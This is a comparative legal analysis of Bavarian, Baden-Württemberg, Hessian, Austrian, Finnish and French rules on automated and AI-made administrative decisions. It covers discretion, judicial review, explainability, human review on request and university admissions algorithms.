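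The Bavarian association of grammar-school teachers (Bayerischer Philologenverband) had proposed in its *Stellungnahme des Bayerischen Philologenverbandes zum Entwurf des Fünften Modernisierungsgesetzes Bayern* (2026) that authorities label decisions based on AI, offer human review on request and keep enough trained staff to continue working during a system failure or cyberattack. It also wanted a pilot project outside schools, limited at first to decisions without discretion. The two sentences in the July bill include none of these proposals.

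### The government's case and the opposition's

The government argues that AI will make decisions "more efficient, faster and more consistent". Herrmann added that AI gives decisions a broader base of knowledge, and that people also make mistakes and issue decisions that fail in court. He named grants and procurement, the approval of markets, and simple building permits as sensible first uses. According to the agency report carried by Antenne Bayern, events and car registration are further examples, but the government has not decided where or when authorities will use the new power.

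Some of these examples are odd choices for a law that matters mainly because it opens discretionary decisions to AI. A building permit in Bavaria is a rule-bound decision, and the authority has discretion mostly when the builder wants an exemption. Car registration, which authorities may already automate under the federal limit, is also largely rule-bound.

Grants are a better example. If 600 clubs applied to a state fund for musical instruments, three officials might read the first applications in March and the last in November. The officials have discretion and a guideline on how to use it. A system that read all 600 in one week might well treat similar clubs more alike, and a wrong refusal would cost a club some money but would not force it to close. The government's case is good for this kind of decision. But a law limited to grants would have been enough to allow it, and the law parliament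 passed also covers orders to stop building work and bans on running a business.

Herrmann is right to compare AI with real officials, who get tired and overlook things. But the bill doesn't require authorities to make that comparison, so an authority could introduce an AI system without first showing that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff do. Herrmann also said that doubting AI in the administration today follows the same logic as opposing e-mail there 30 years ago. That is a poor analogy, because e-mail only delivers a decision that someone has already made.

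From the opposition, Horst Arnold of the SPD said citizens need decisions made with understanding rather than the results of a calculation. Stefan Löw of the AfD said only humans can weigh the considerations in a discretionary decision. Both repeat the federal finance committee's earlier claim that discretion needs a human will, and the reports of the debate contain no new argument for it.

Johannes Becher of the Greens accepts modern technology in standard procedures but wants people to decide where a case needs experience and tact. He called the law a "blank cheque" because it contains no restrictions and doesn't ensure that citizens can see how AI is used. This is a stronger objection than one that depends on what machines will never be able to do. Markus Saller of the Free Voters replied that one must not "define and regulate to death".

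The Bavarian bill does not define where AI may decide, so each authority chooses for its own procedures, whereas § 35a leaves that choice to lawmakers. For measures that affect fundamental rights as seriously as a trade ban, it is doubtful whether one general sentence about automatic devices is a sufficient decision by parliament.

### What a court would have to review

The most precise criticism came from the association of the judges who will hear the lawsuits, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen. In its letter to the State Chancellery of 7 July 2026, *Deregulierung und Entbürokratisierung* (2026), the association calls it highly doubtful that an AI based on probabilities can properly weigh an individual case and give the reasons that Article 39 of the procedure act requires. Those reasons should show which considerations guided the authority's discretion.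 The association also asks which considerations a court is supposed to examine under § 114 VwGO if it remains unclear how the AI reached its result.

The doubt about weighing is the weaker part of the letter's argument. An official who predicts whether the roofer will keep up his instalments is also estimating a probability. Testing a system on cases would show how well it weighs, but the letter includes no such tests. Language models also write reasons readily, and those reasons often read well.

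The question about court review is harder, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones behind its decision. Suppose a village brass band applies to the instrument fund for 3,000 euros, and a language model refuses. The notice states that the fund is nearly empty and that two other bands teach more children. From the notice, a judge can confirm that the authority knew it had a choice, that refusal was a lawful outcome and that the reasons fit the purpose of the fund. The judge can also check the figures. But the model may have marked the band down because its chairman writes clumsy German, which would be an unlawful reason and would not appear in the notice.

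Judges face the same problem with people. A building official who dislikes the garage owner's football club is unlikely to write that in the file. Courts mostly review the authority's written reasons, whether or not they were the real ones, but can question the official if they become suspicious. Questioning a model is much less useful because its account of an earlier answer is just more generated text. However, an expert could give the model the same application again in better German and see whether the answer changes, which isn't possible with an official who remembers the case.

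This test works only if the authority has kept the application, the instructions given to the model and the exact model version. The bill doesn't require authorities to keep any of these, so the judges have found a serious gap, but lawmakers could narrow it by requiring such records. The judges' letter does not show that a court could never review a machine's weighing.

There is also a legal problem that better records would not solve. If courts decide that a model's output doesn't count as exercising discretion, the Bavarian law will achieve little for discretionary decisions, however good the reasons in the notice are. Courts could instead accept that parliament has allowed authorities to exercise discretion through a machine, and treat the generated reasons as the authority's own. Bavaria can't settle this by changing § 114, because it is a federal rule of court procedure.

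The government responds to such worries by pointing out that people can still go to court. They can, but this doesn't answer the judges' question about what they should review when a case reaches them. It also does little for the brass band, because a dispute over 3,000 euros is probably too small for it to sue. Bavaria abolished the internal objection procedure for most kinds of decision in 2007, so in many fields no official has to look at a complaint before it reaches a judge.

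If the band wins its case and the court sends the application back to the authority, the bill doesn't require an official to make the second decision, so the band could get another refusal from the same model.

Becher and Arnold both expect a surge of lawsuits, and Arnold says the law will only move bureaucracy from the authorities to the courts. They may be right, but nobody can know until the first systems are in use. The judges' association also argues that the change removes no bureaucracy because the authority still has to check the same points. But the government wants to do the same checks with less staff time, which this argument doesn't address.

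### Narrower proposals in Baden-Württemberg and Hesse

Exactly one year before the Bavarian vote, the government of neighbouring Baden-Württemberg sent its parliament a much more cautious text. Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (2025) would allow fully automated decisions, including decisions by AI, only where the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. The authority must also ask whether the interests of the people affected outweigh the case for automation. As a rule they do not if one of these conditions is met:

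- the person has freely and expressly agreed
- the person can file an objection, and the decision on it is not fully automated
- the authority grants what the person asked for without interfering with anyone else's rights
- nothing in the file suggests that the case is unusual

The bill also provides for a trial. An authority has to notify its supervisors and the state interior ministry at least a month before it starts, run the system for one to two years and submit an evaluation if it wants to continue. The state government can then approve permanent use by ordinance. The evaluation provides evidence that the bill doesn't otherwise require, but an authority that wants to keep its system can't be the most sceptical evaluator of it.

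In May 2025, the Green parliamentary group in Hesse introduced a bill, the *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung (HKIVerwG)*, that lies between the other two on discretion. It would generally let AI issue administrative acts, but not make discretionary decisions unless settled practice already binds the authority to a particular result in uniform cases. *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides from the German e-government centre NEGZ, labels the bill's basic approach "AI Welcome".

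The Hessian Greens argue that exercising discretion requires a human will, and that nobody can reliably bind an AI that keeps learning. They see no discretion left for the AI to misuse where the principle of equality already obliges the authority to follow its practice. An authority can avoid the problem of continued learning by using a language model that stays fixed after training. Relying on settled practice becomes more problematic over time, because after some years of automation most recent decisions will have come from the AI rather than from officials, and fewer officials will have seen enough cases to notice that the practice needs to change.

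The Hessian bill deals with such mistakes better than the Bavarian one. Each written decision issued by AI must say so, and the recipient then has a month to demand a free review by a human. If it does, the original decision no longer counts as served, and only a human may issue a new one. The brass band could get an official to read its application without going to court if it asked within the month.

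Three decisions show how differently the texts would work. The answers are based only on the wording of the bills, without considering limits from the constitution and EU law.

| May a machine decide alone? | Bavaria | Baden-Württemberg | Hesse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the roofer's firm because he is unreliable (bound) | yes | as a rule, if a human decides on any objection | yes, with human review on request |
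| Banning him from other trades as well (discretionary) | yes | no | only if settled practice dictates the result |
| Granting the brass band 3,000 euros (discretionary) | yes | no | only if settled practice dictates the result |

All three bills would let a machine close the roofer's firm, the most damaging of these decisions. Yet Baden-Württemberg would forbid a machine to give the band its money. One of its conditions favours automation when the authority simply grants an application, but that condition applies only after the authority has ruled out discretion, which it cannot do in the band's case.

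## Austria and Finland: human review on request, and rules written in advance

On 23 September 2026 Austria's National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to let authorities issue written decisions that no official has approved. Like the Bavarian law, the Austrian amendment does not exclude discretionary decisions. But anyone who receives an automated decision can demand a human one within two weeks, without giving a reason. Finland took another route in 2023, allowing a machine to decide alone only by rules that people wrote beforehand.

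The Austrian provision is § 18a of the General Administrative Procedure Act (*Allgemeines Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, AVG). Its wording comes from the government bill of June 2026, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*. After the National Council, the amendment had to go to the Federal Council, which represents the provinces. Under the bill, it takes effect at the end of the day it is promulgated.

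### Control instead of a human will

Until this amendment, the AVG required an official to approve every written decision, even when a computer produced thousands of them. The constitution does not require this. According to Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the bill, the Constitutional Court ruled in 1987 that a decision needs no signature and need not result from a particular person's act of will. However, the authority named on the decision must actually have caused it and must be able to exert a "determining influence" on the process that produces it.

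Under this ruling, the German finance committee's argument for the federal limit fails in Austria, because if no decision needs an individual act of will, discretionary ones don't either. The court asks whether the authority controls the machine. In 1980 it had accepted that an authority has this control if it has approved the program and the program leaves no leeway to the staff who enter the data. The judges were thinking of rule programs, whose answers all follow from what the authority approved. It is much less clear how an authority could control a language model in this sense.

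### Which cases are eligible

An authority may automate decisions only in matters that a regulation or statute allows. The highest authority in the field, such as a minister or, for a town's own affairs, the municipal council, names the eligible matters in a regulation. If it has not done so, the authority that wants to automate may issue the regulation itself. In the ministry's draft of March 2026, only the highest authority had this power, according to the draft's notes, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*. A statute can also permit automation in its field directly, or forbid it. Humans still decide appeals and similar proceedings. In penal matters, § 18a covers only simplified penalty orders and "anonymous" fines, which authorities send out without knowing who committed the offence. Austria issued about 5.8 million of these fines in 2024, according to the draft's impact assessment,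 Parlament Österreich's *Vorblatt*.

To be fully automated, a matter must be suitable in view of its facts, legal questions and the state of the art. The government considers this clearest for mass procedures that the law largely determines and that depend on submitted documents or entries in a form. It adds that neither discretion nor the latitude left by vague legal terms rules out full automation "from the outset". Parlament Österreich's notes cite scholars who would allow it where the administration can settle in advance, by regulation or internal order, how it will use its discretion.

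The test in § 18a therefore depends on how hard a decision is, while the German federal rule depends on the decision's legal category. The Austrian test is better for the indebted roofer, because a forecast about his character is hard to call suitable for a machine, even though a trade ban is a bound decision. But the administration judges first what is suitable, as it does under the German tax and social codes, and the Constitutional Court can strike down a regulation only if a case reaches it.

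The argument about discretion also applies only to programs that follow rules written in advance. If officials decide beforehand that the fifth cheese stall gets no permit, such a program can carry out that decision. A language model that weighs each application afresh would be exercising discretion itself. The notes give no reason why it should, but the bill doesn't forbid it.

### What the system must be able to do

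The authority has to secure its determining influence by technical and organisational measures. At a minimum, the bill requires:

- sufficient technical traceability of the system
- a documented test phase before use
- the possibility for the authority to intervene in the process
- continuing checks that keep the decisions lawful and let the authority revoke faulty ones in time

The authority must also publish on its website which matters it automates, with information about the logic involved. It may automate only procedures that begin after publication. Each decision must carry a notice that it was made by a machine. If the legal basis for automation is missing, the decision does not come into existence. If the authority skipped the test phase, the decision is unlawful but stands unless the recipient objects.

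Rule programs easily meet the traceability requirement. The head of the office approves the program, and with it every result the program can produce. The government concedes that the results of learned systems are often impossible to trace or predict exactly, and that irrelevant or discriminatory factors can influence them unnoticed. It still wants to allow these systems, and argues that they must be able to achieve "sufficient" traceability because AI would otherwise be practically unusable. At the least, the authority must have enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results, and it must be able to trace the training data. As a rule, the system may not continue to change by itself. If the law changes, the adapted system needs a new approval and test phase.

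This reasoning starts from the wish to use AI and adjusts the requirement to fit. The forecast is still a workable test. An authority that has run an unchanging model on 2,000 old files knows a good deal about how the model will treat the next one, perhaps more than it knows about how a new official would. But the authority learns least about unusual cases, because few of the old files will involve them.

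In *AVG-Novelle*, its summary of criticisms of the bill, the digital rights organisation epicenter.works objects that no benchmark exists for any of this. The bill does not specify the error rate at which a system fails its test phase. The organisation also argues that the four requirements are ordinary good practice for any government software and do not show who really determines the result. The first objection is right, but the second goes too far, since an authority that tests a system, checks its output and can stop it has at least some influence over it.

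### Two weeks to get a human decision

The recipient of a fully automated decision can file an objection (*Vorstellung*) with the authority within two weeks. The objection must be in writing and make clear which decision the person wants cancelled, but it doesn't have to give reasons. It cancels the decision retroactively, whether or not the decision was lawful, and only a human may approve the new one. The person can then challenge the new decision before an administrative court, which can examine all questions of fact and law. Penalty orders and anonymous fines follow their own procedures.

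This is an excellent remedy for someone who suspects a mistake. In Austria, the Bavarian brass band could request human review in two lines. In Bavaria it would have to sue, and might then get its second refusal from the same model.

Objecting cancels the whole decision, even if it granted part of what the applicant asked for. If someone applied for 900 euros and got 600, the bill does not require the official to award at least 600 again, so a cautious person may choose not to object.

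The March draft had offered a second way to reach a human. Applicants could refuse automation in their application, and other parties could refuse it within a week of learning about the procedure. The June bill dropped this right. epicenter.works wants it back because automated errors are hard to recognise afterwards. However, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) doubted that many people would use it, since choosing a human would usually mean waiting longer. They wrote this in the group's own opinion on the draft, *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*. The right would have been most useful to applicants who already knew that their case was unusual.

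The authority can also revoke or change an automated decision on its own initiative, after the two-week objection period ends and within two months of issuing the decision. It doesn't have to show that the decision was unlawful, but it must protect acquired rights as far as possible. The government compares this power to an emergency brake, for use when the authority suspects that one fault has affected many cases. Using it can help people who never noticed an error that harmed them, but can also take money away from people who did nothing wrong and thought the matter was closed.

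### The debate in Vienna

Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, told the National Council that technology should support the administration and not replace it, according to the parliamentary press report *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026). He named fee notices and general subsidies as uses. The government expects considerable savings, but its impact assessment gives no figure because nobody yet knows which authorities will use the new power and for what.

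Wolfgang Gerstl of the conservative ÖVP said that no decision would simply be left to an AI. Muna Duzdar of the Social Democrats said the point was to automate the handling of existing data, not to have AI work on the facts of a case independently. That may well describe what the coalition plans to do first, but the bill would allow more. Its notes discuss at length how a learned system can issue decisions with no official checking them.

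Süleyman Zorba of the Greens criticised the law for allowing automation without setting rules, because the responsible authority, not parliament, decides where to automate. He also asked who is responsible for mistakes, and thought the two-month power of revocation was bad for legal certainty. His first objection is the most serious. The bill has more rules than Bavaria's on how an authority may automate, but it offers little beyond the word "suitable" on where. epicenter.works wants the statute itself to exclude sensitive fields such as asylum and social assistance. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, proposed a milder remedy, a compulsory consultation on each regulation to check whether the procedure is suitable.

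Veit Dengler, an MP without a parliamentary group, criticised the lack of a distinction between plain automation and generative AI, and thought the risks too high without one. epicenter.works makes the same complaint and supports it with a finding that specialised legal AI systems produced false information in 17 to 33 per cent of cases. The figure comes from a Stanford study of legal research tools that is about two years old, so it is weak evidence of a current model's error rate. *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), an open letter the organisation sent three weeks before the vote, gives a more recent example, a mistake by the state's own AI assistant "ida", but a single mistake doesn't establish an error rate either. The case for separate rules doesn't depend on these numbers, because an authority can read a rule program before approving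 it but can only test a language model.

Klagsverband (2026), an association that supports victims of discrimination, called the plans understandable but warned that automated systems can reproduce or even reinforce structural discrimination. The right to object to a decision is a weak protection against this, because a woman who receives 50 euros less than a man in the same position sees only her own decision.

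### Finland's limit

Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act, effective 1 May 2023. Under section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if, according to the authority's prior assessment, nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official or another member of staff has assessed the parts that do. The automatic decision must also be based on processing rules that people have drawn up from the applicable law and the authority's prior assessment.

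Like Austria's test, "case-by-case consideration" cuts across the German categories. It covers a choice between lawful outcomes, a vague condition, or two witnesses who contradict each other. The second situation is useful because it divides the work within a single case. An official could decide whether a trader is reliable, and the program could check the trader's age and the fee and issue the permit.

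The requirement about processing rules excludes learned models as decision-makers. People choose a model's training data and write its instructions, but they don't write the rules it uses to get from a file to a result. The requirement would exclude even a language model that had agreed with experienced officials in all of 10,000 test cases. The Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had pressed for legislation partly because the constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of what they do. Officials can answer for a rule they wrote. A model can still help an official prepare a decision, but it is less clear whether it may sort claims between the program and a human. If it may, a learned system could determine which claims a human handles, even though it formally decides none of them.

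Section 53f adds that an authority may decide automatically only if the person concerned can ask it, free of charge, to correct the decision. Under the general rules, the person has 30 days to ask, about twice as long as in Austria, and an official deals with the request. The request does not by itself cancel the decision, which makes the Finnish remedy weaker than the Austrian one.

The phrase about the authority's own prior assessment is the weak point. An authority that fails to foresee a complication will not classify it as needing consideration, so the case then counts as routine under the rules.

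### One claim under both laws

Suppose both countries had this rule:

*The authority must pay a heating allowance of 400 euros if the applicant's regular income last year was below 18,000 euros.*

A retired cook applies and uploads a short letter with the form. It explains that her pension came to 16,500 euros, but her tax record shows 21,600 because a former employer lost a lawsuit and paid her 5,100 euros in wages from years ago. Deciding whether the back pay is "regular" income takes judgement, though most officials would probably find that it isn't. The decision is bound, so the German exclusion of discretion would not prevent automating it.

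In Austria, a minister has named heating allowances in a regulation, and the authority has tested a rule program and disclosed that it uses it. If none of the test files contained back pay, the tests did not reveal the problem. The program compares 21,600 with 18,000 and refuses the allowance. It does not read the letter, and the bill does not require the system to pass unusual cases to an official, so the cook is the first person who can notice the mistake, when she opens the refusal. The explanatory notes mention a plain-language summary with each decision, but the bill does not require one.

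If she objects within two weeks, the refusal lapses and an official takes over. She need not give reasons, but without them the official starts with the same file and the same 21,600 euros, and might miss the letter too. She would do better to mention the back pay again. If she lets the two weeks pass, her remaining hope is that an official finds the case in a random check. The authority may change a decision in her favour at any time, but she has no right to require it.

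A language model might have used the letter to identify the unusual feature of her case before the decision and paid her the same afternoon, without a human having to notice it. If the model had misread the letter, it would have refused her as the rule program did, but the refusal might have included a plausible explanation of why back pay is regular income, which she might have found harder to doubt than a bare number.

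In Finland, somebody has to think about the word "regular" before the first claim arrives. A careful drafter will see that regular income can't be higher than total income, so the program can safely pay everyone whose tax record shows less than 18,000 euros and send everyone else to an official. The cook's claim then reaches an official before any decision is made. The official reads the letter and decides about the back pay, and the program can do the rest. The cook waits longer than she would if a good language model decided her claim, but she doesn't have to object to anything.

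If a careless drafter replaced "regular income" with "income on the tax record", the program would refuse everyone whose recorded income was above the limit. The Finnish cook would then be in the same position as the Austrian one, except that the Finnish cook would have 30 days to notice the mistake instead of two weeks.

Her neighbour won the same lawsuit but didn't upload a letter, because he didn't know that the word "regular" mattered. Under the careful Finnish rule, an official still looks at his claim because his income is above the limit, and can ask where the money came from. In Austria, neither the rule program nor the language model has any information about the back pay, and he has little reason to object because he doesn't know that it matters.

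## France's test of control over the algorithm

In spring 2018 the French Senate tried to reserve for humans every official decision that takes judgement, but the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, overruled it. French law therefore lets authorities automate discretionary decisions as well as rule-bound ones, provided they control the algorithm and can explain in detail how it dealt with the person concerned. A rule-based program can meet this condition. It is much less clear that a language model can, and the constitutional ruling that upheld the law offers support for both views.

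### Bound decisions and light review

The French *compétence liée* is narrower than the German bound decision. Since a 1999 ruling known as *Montaignac*, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has treated an authority as bound only if it must take a certain decision without having to assess the facts of the case. An authority that retires a civil servant at the statutory age limit is bound, because it needs only a date of birth. An authority that bans the indebted roofer from his trade is not bound under French law, even if the statute uses the word "must", because it first has to judge his reliability.

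When an authority has discretionary power (*pouvoir discrétionnaire*), French courts check fully whether it had the power to act, followed the procedure, got the facts and the law right and pursued a proper purpose. They usually annul the choice itself only for a manifest error of assessment (*erreur manifeste d'appréciation*), a mistake anyone can see. If an instrument fund prefers two bands that teach many children to a third that teaches few, a judge will not overturn that choice. Giving the whole year's budget to a band with two members might be a manifest error.

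An authority must look at each case even when courts review its decisions lightly. In *Crédit foncier de France* (1970), two owners applied for a public grant to improve their building, and the awarding body refused under its own guidelines. The Conseil d'État upheld the refusal because the owners had pointed to nothing unusual about their situation. But it held that an authority with guidelines must examine each application, and may depart from the guidelines if the particular situation or the public interest justifies it.

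A program that applies fixed criteria to discretionary cases works like a guideline from which nobody can depart. Left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale used this argument in 2018 against the article on automated decisions. They pointed out in their amendment that courts treat a failure to examine a case individually as an error of law.

### The Senate's proposal

The article belonged to a bill that adapted France's 1978 Data Protection Act to the GDPR. Until then, the Act had prohibited decisions with legal effects that were based solely on automated processing of a person's profile or personality. For individual decisions by public authorities, the bill replaced the prohibition with conditions. Paula Forteza (2018), the rapporteur who steered the bill through committee in the Assemblée, set out the main conditions in *Amendement n° CL235*. The authority had to tell people about the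 algorithm, leave them the usual rights of appeal and keep sensitive data out of the processing.

The bill already required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and its changes. A second amendment, Forteza's *Amendement n° CL237* (2018), specified that the authority must therefore be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case. The amendment aimed to stop authorities from automating decisions with algorithms that they no longer control and cannot explain. Forteza's example was deep learning, the technique used to train large neural networks, including language models.

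In *Amendement n° COM-60*, the Senate's rapporteur, Sophie Joissains (2018), proposed a much stricter limit. Authorities could fully automate a decision only if the algorithm did no more than strictly apply statutes or regulations to facts that had already been established and legally classified outside the algorithm.

Joissains saw three dangers in the bill. An algorithm may overlook relevant circumstances that nobody programmed it to consider. A learning system may choose and weight its own criteria, so even the authority does not know them. And programmers may in effect make new rules without following the procedure for making regulations. Joissains's example of the last danger was Admission post-bac (APB), the previous system for assigning school-leavers to universities. It had ranked applicants by criteria that had a weak legal basis, appeared in no regulation and were not public. Joissains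 accused the administration of using the machines' reputation for infallibility to hide its own choices.

The proposal would have closed the gap that § 35a leaves in Germany. An official would have had to decide whether the roofer was unreliable before a machine could issue the ban, because that is a question of legal classification. The retired cook would also have been better off, because someone would have had to decide whether her back pay was "regular" income before a program compared any figures.

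But the wording was hard to apply to ordinary cases. A salary of 16,000 euros is plainly regular income, but calling it that is still a legal classification. If an official has to make that classification separately for each of 200,000 claimants, little is left to automate. If officials can decide once that salaries count as regular income, the program can handle most claims, but the authority must then foresee the exceptions, as in Finland. The amendment doesn't specify which approach it requires.

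Joissains's first version also made an exception for inspections and investigations, such as the decision to audit a taxpayer. These decisions are discretionary, but in her view they do no legal harm by themselves. So even the Senate's committee did not treat discretion as the whole problem, and it made much the same distinction as Covilla does with the fruit vendors. A badly targeted inspection can still hurt people. In October 2024, fifteen organisations went to the Conseil d'État to challenge the algorithm that the national family benefits fund uses to score claimants.

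The full Senate removed the exception at the request of the government and the Socialist group. The government's digital minister argued that algorithms should only assist tax investigators (Joissains, 2018, *Rapport relatif à la protection des données personnelles*). Joissains noticed a contradiction, because the government's own bill would have let tax offices fully automate these decisions, and the government had counted on the budget gains in its impact assessment.

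### What parliament enacted

The two houses failed to agree on 6 April 2018. Four days later Forteza (2018), in *Rapport relatif à la protection des données personnelles*, explained why the Assemblée rejected the Senate's version. Its members had come to agree that the problem was a lack of transparency and citizen control, not the use of algorithms. Openness and effective appeals would protect people better than a restriction, without hindering innovation in public services. Forteza also objected that the Senate's text left unclear which decisions an authority could automate.

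The objection about uncertainty was sound. The argument about transparency addresses only part of Joissains's case. If the ministry had published APB's criteria, students and courts could have challenged them much earlier. But publishing a rule that leaves out back pay does not correct it, and the cook gains little from reading the rule unless she also appeals.

Joissains replied that the Assemblée's duty to explain would keep out "black boxes", but would not stop an authority from neglecting its discretion or making rules through software. The Senate's committee restored its test on 18 April. Joissains also quoted President Macron, who had said in a speech three weeks earlier that algorithms should not have a monopoly on decisions. But under the French constitution, the government can ask the Assemblée to decide alone when the houses disagree, and the Assemblée's version became law in June.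 After a renumbering, it is now Article 47 of the 1978 Act.

| | The Senate's committee, April 2018 | The law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What a machine may decide alone | cases in which it strictly applies rules to facts that something else has established and classified | any individual administrative decision, if the authority meets the conditions |
| Sensitive data | not allowed | not allowed |
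| Administrative appeals | a machine may not decide them alone | a machine may not decide them alone |
| Notice that an algorithm was used is missing | the decision is void, even if the algorithm only assisted an official | the decision is void only if it was fully automated, and only since July 2020 |

The rule on appeals came from the Senate and was its main success. The government introduced the weaker sanction for a missing notice, arguing in its amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that the notice is an essential safeguard only when the algorithm decides alone. Joissains found it odd that the administration wanted to start automating decisions at once but needed two more years before it could reliably state on them that they were automated.

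### The constitutional ruling of June 2018

Before the law came into force, senators referred it to the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. They argued that an authority that relies only on an algorithm gives up its power to assess individual situations, and that with "self-learning" algorithms the authority could not even know the rules behind its own decisions. The court rejected both complaints in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but its interpretation of the law matters more than the result.

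On the first complaint, the court accepted that an authority can assess a person's situation through an algorithm alone, if it does so by "rules and criteria defined in advance" by the controller, the body responsible for the processing. It did not ask for a human act of will, and it did not distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions. It then named three conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

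- the decision mentions the algorithm, and the authority explains its main features to the person on request
- the person can bring an administrative appeal, which the authority must decide without relying solely on the algorithm
- the algorithm processes no sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership

The court inferred from the duty to explain that an authority cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if certain legally protected secrets or interests prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works. A benefits office that wants to keep its fraud criteria confidential can use them to choose which files its staff examine, but not to refuse a claim automatically.

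The ban on sensitive data applies regardless of how much choice the authority has. An authority may have no choice about issuing a parking permit to a person with a certain degree of disability, but it needs health data to do so, and Article 47 therefore does not let a machine decide. The ban also causes problems for language models that read letters. The cook might mention in hers that the heating matters because of her husband's bronchitis, and a model that reads the letter would process that information, which a form with fixed fields never asks for. An authority could have staff screen all letters first, but then a human would still have to read them.

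The appeal brings in a human, but less forcefully than an Austrian objection, which cancels the automated decision even if it gives no reasons. In France the decision stays in force during an administrative appeal until the authority changes it, and the law generally treats two months of silence as a refusal. It is hard to see how silence could meet the court's requirement that the authority decide without relying only on the algorithm, since nobody may have opened the file.

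The ruling leaves unclear what remains of *Crédit foncier*. The court stressed that the law lets authorities apply only the rules in force, and these include the duty to examine each case. On the better view, therefore, an authority may automate grants by fixed criteria, but a refusal remains unlawful if the application contained something unusual that the program could not take into account. The authority would then need a way to pick out such applications before it refuses them. One could instead argue that parliament has now allowed authorities to decide by criteria alone and has moved the examination of unusual circumstances to the appeal.

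### Is a language model "self-learning"?

"Self-learning" can mean that a system learned its rules from data instead of receiving them from programmers, or that it keeps changing its rules while in use. The court's ban concerns the second meaning. An individual decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the controller's "control and validation".

A program might score grant applications and adjust its own threshold every night. A club with 62 points could then get a grant on Monday, while a similar club would need 65 on Thursday, although no official decided to raise the threshold. Under the ruling, the authority may not leave decisions to this program unless somebody checks and approves each change.

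A language model normally does not revise its own rules as it handles applications. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets during training, and reading an application does not change them. The model may answer the same application differently a second time because such systems usually choose their words partly at random, but this inconsistency does not change the rules.

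This supports a permissive reading. An authority could write its criteria into the model's instructions, test one version on old files, approve it and allow no changes without a new test. The court expressly excluded only algorithms that revise themselves without control, and it could easily have excluded all learned systems if it had meant to. But if the authority used a model over the internet and the supplier replaced it with a newer version, the rules would have changed without the authority's approval. The same problem arises if the system keeps notes on earlier cases and consults them in later ones, even if the model's weights stay fixed.

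The strict reading relies on the rest of the ruling, which requires the controller to define the rules and criteria in advance. Nobody defines the rules by which a language model decides a case. The instructions contain criteria, but the model's training determines how it applies them. The authority must also be able to explain in detail how the system treated a particular person. Forteza wrote that duty into the bill to exclude deep learning, the technique used to build language models.

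Under a 2017 regulation, people can ask how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weightings it applied to their situation, and which operations it carried out (Guglielmi, 2023, *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français*). Suppose that a French fund for musical instruments gives up to 30 points for teaching children, and a language model awards a village brass band 11. The authority can tell the band that up to 30 points were available, but it cannot say with confidence why the band got 11 and not 19. Asking the model would only produce more text, which may not reflect how it arrived at the score.

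Guglielmi does not think that AI changes the basic legal problem. He describes current AI as algorithms, lists of instructions and rules that lead to decisions either directly or through probabilities. The software that runs a language model fits this description, but its instructions describe how to multiply and add numbers. None of them concerns brass bands, so the band would still not know why it lost even if an authority published every line.

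The permissive reading is right that a fixed and tested model does not violate the ban on self-revision. Article 47 also imposes a separate duty to explain, however, and on that point the strict reading fits the text better. Tests on old files show how a model usually behaves. The Austrian government wants to accept this as sufficient traceability, but the French provision requires an explanation of the individual case.

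A court might not adopt the strict reading. The reasons given for an amendment don't bind courts, the Conseil constitutionnel did not repeat the remark about deep learning, and neither the Act nor the ruling defines how detailed an explanation must be. A court might be satisfied if the authority named the criteria, the facts the model relied on and the reasons the model generated. It might also be more lenient when the model does only part of the work. If a model finds the sentence about back pay in the cook's letter and a rule program applies a published rule to it, the authority can show the cook both the sentence and the rule. The ban on sensitive data would still apply to the letter.

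### University admissions

French university admissions have used algorithms in two ways when courses have too many applicants. From 2011, the APB system assigned places on non-selective degree courses without human involvement. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes how APB ranked applicants by home education district, then by how high they had placed the course on their list, then by family situation, and drew lots to break any remaining ties.

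APB followed fixed rules, and the ministry hoped that uniform criteria would prevent favouritism. The system still became a scandal. It took no account of what applicants had studied or how well they were likely to do. Those who complained received a standard letter that did not mention how the algorithm worked. In August 2017 the data protection authority, CNIL, ordered the ministry to end several breaches of the law, including the full automation of decisions. In December the Conseil d'État ruled that universities could draw lots only in exceptional cases, to choose between a small number of applicants.

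Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018 and returned the choice to the universities. When a non-selective course has too many applicants, the head of the institution admits them according to how well their plans, previous education and skills fit the course. A committee at each institution sets detailed criteria and proposes the answers to applications. A national algorithm then combines the institutions' rankings with quotas, such as those for scholarship students, to determine the order in which applicants receive offers. An applicant can ask the head of the education district to reconsider because of illness, disability or family duties.

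An amendment to the 2018 data protection bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, defended this arrangement on the ground that the fit between an applicant and a course cannot be quantified, because it depends largely on how the teaching staff judge the applicant's motivation. Joissains predicted that many committees would quantify it anyway. With thousands of files to rank, they would set the weights in software supplied by the ministry, run it on all the applications and look closely only at those near the cut-off or tied. They could not read every statement of motivation, so they would give all of them a default mark.

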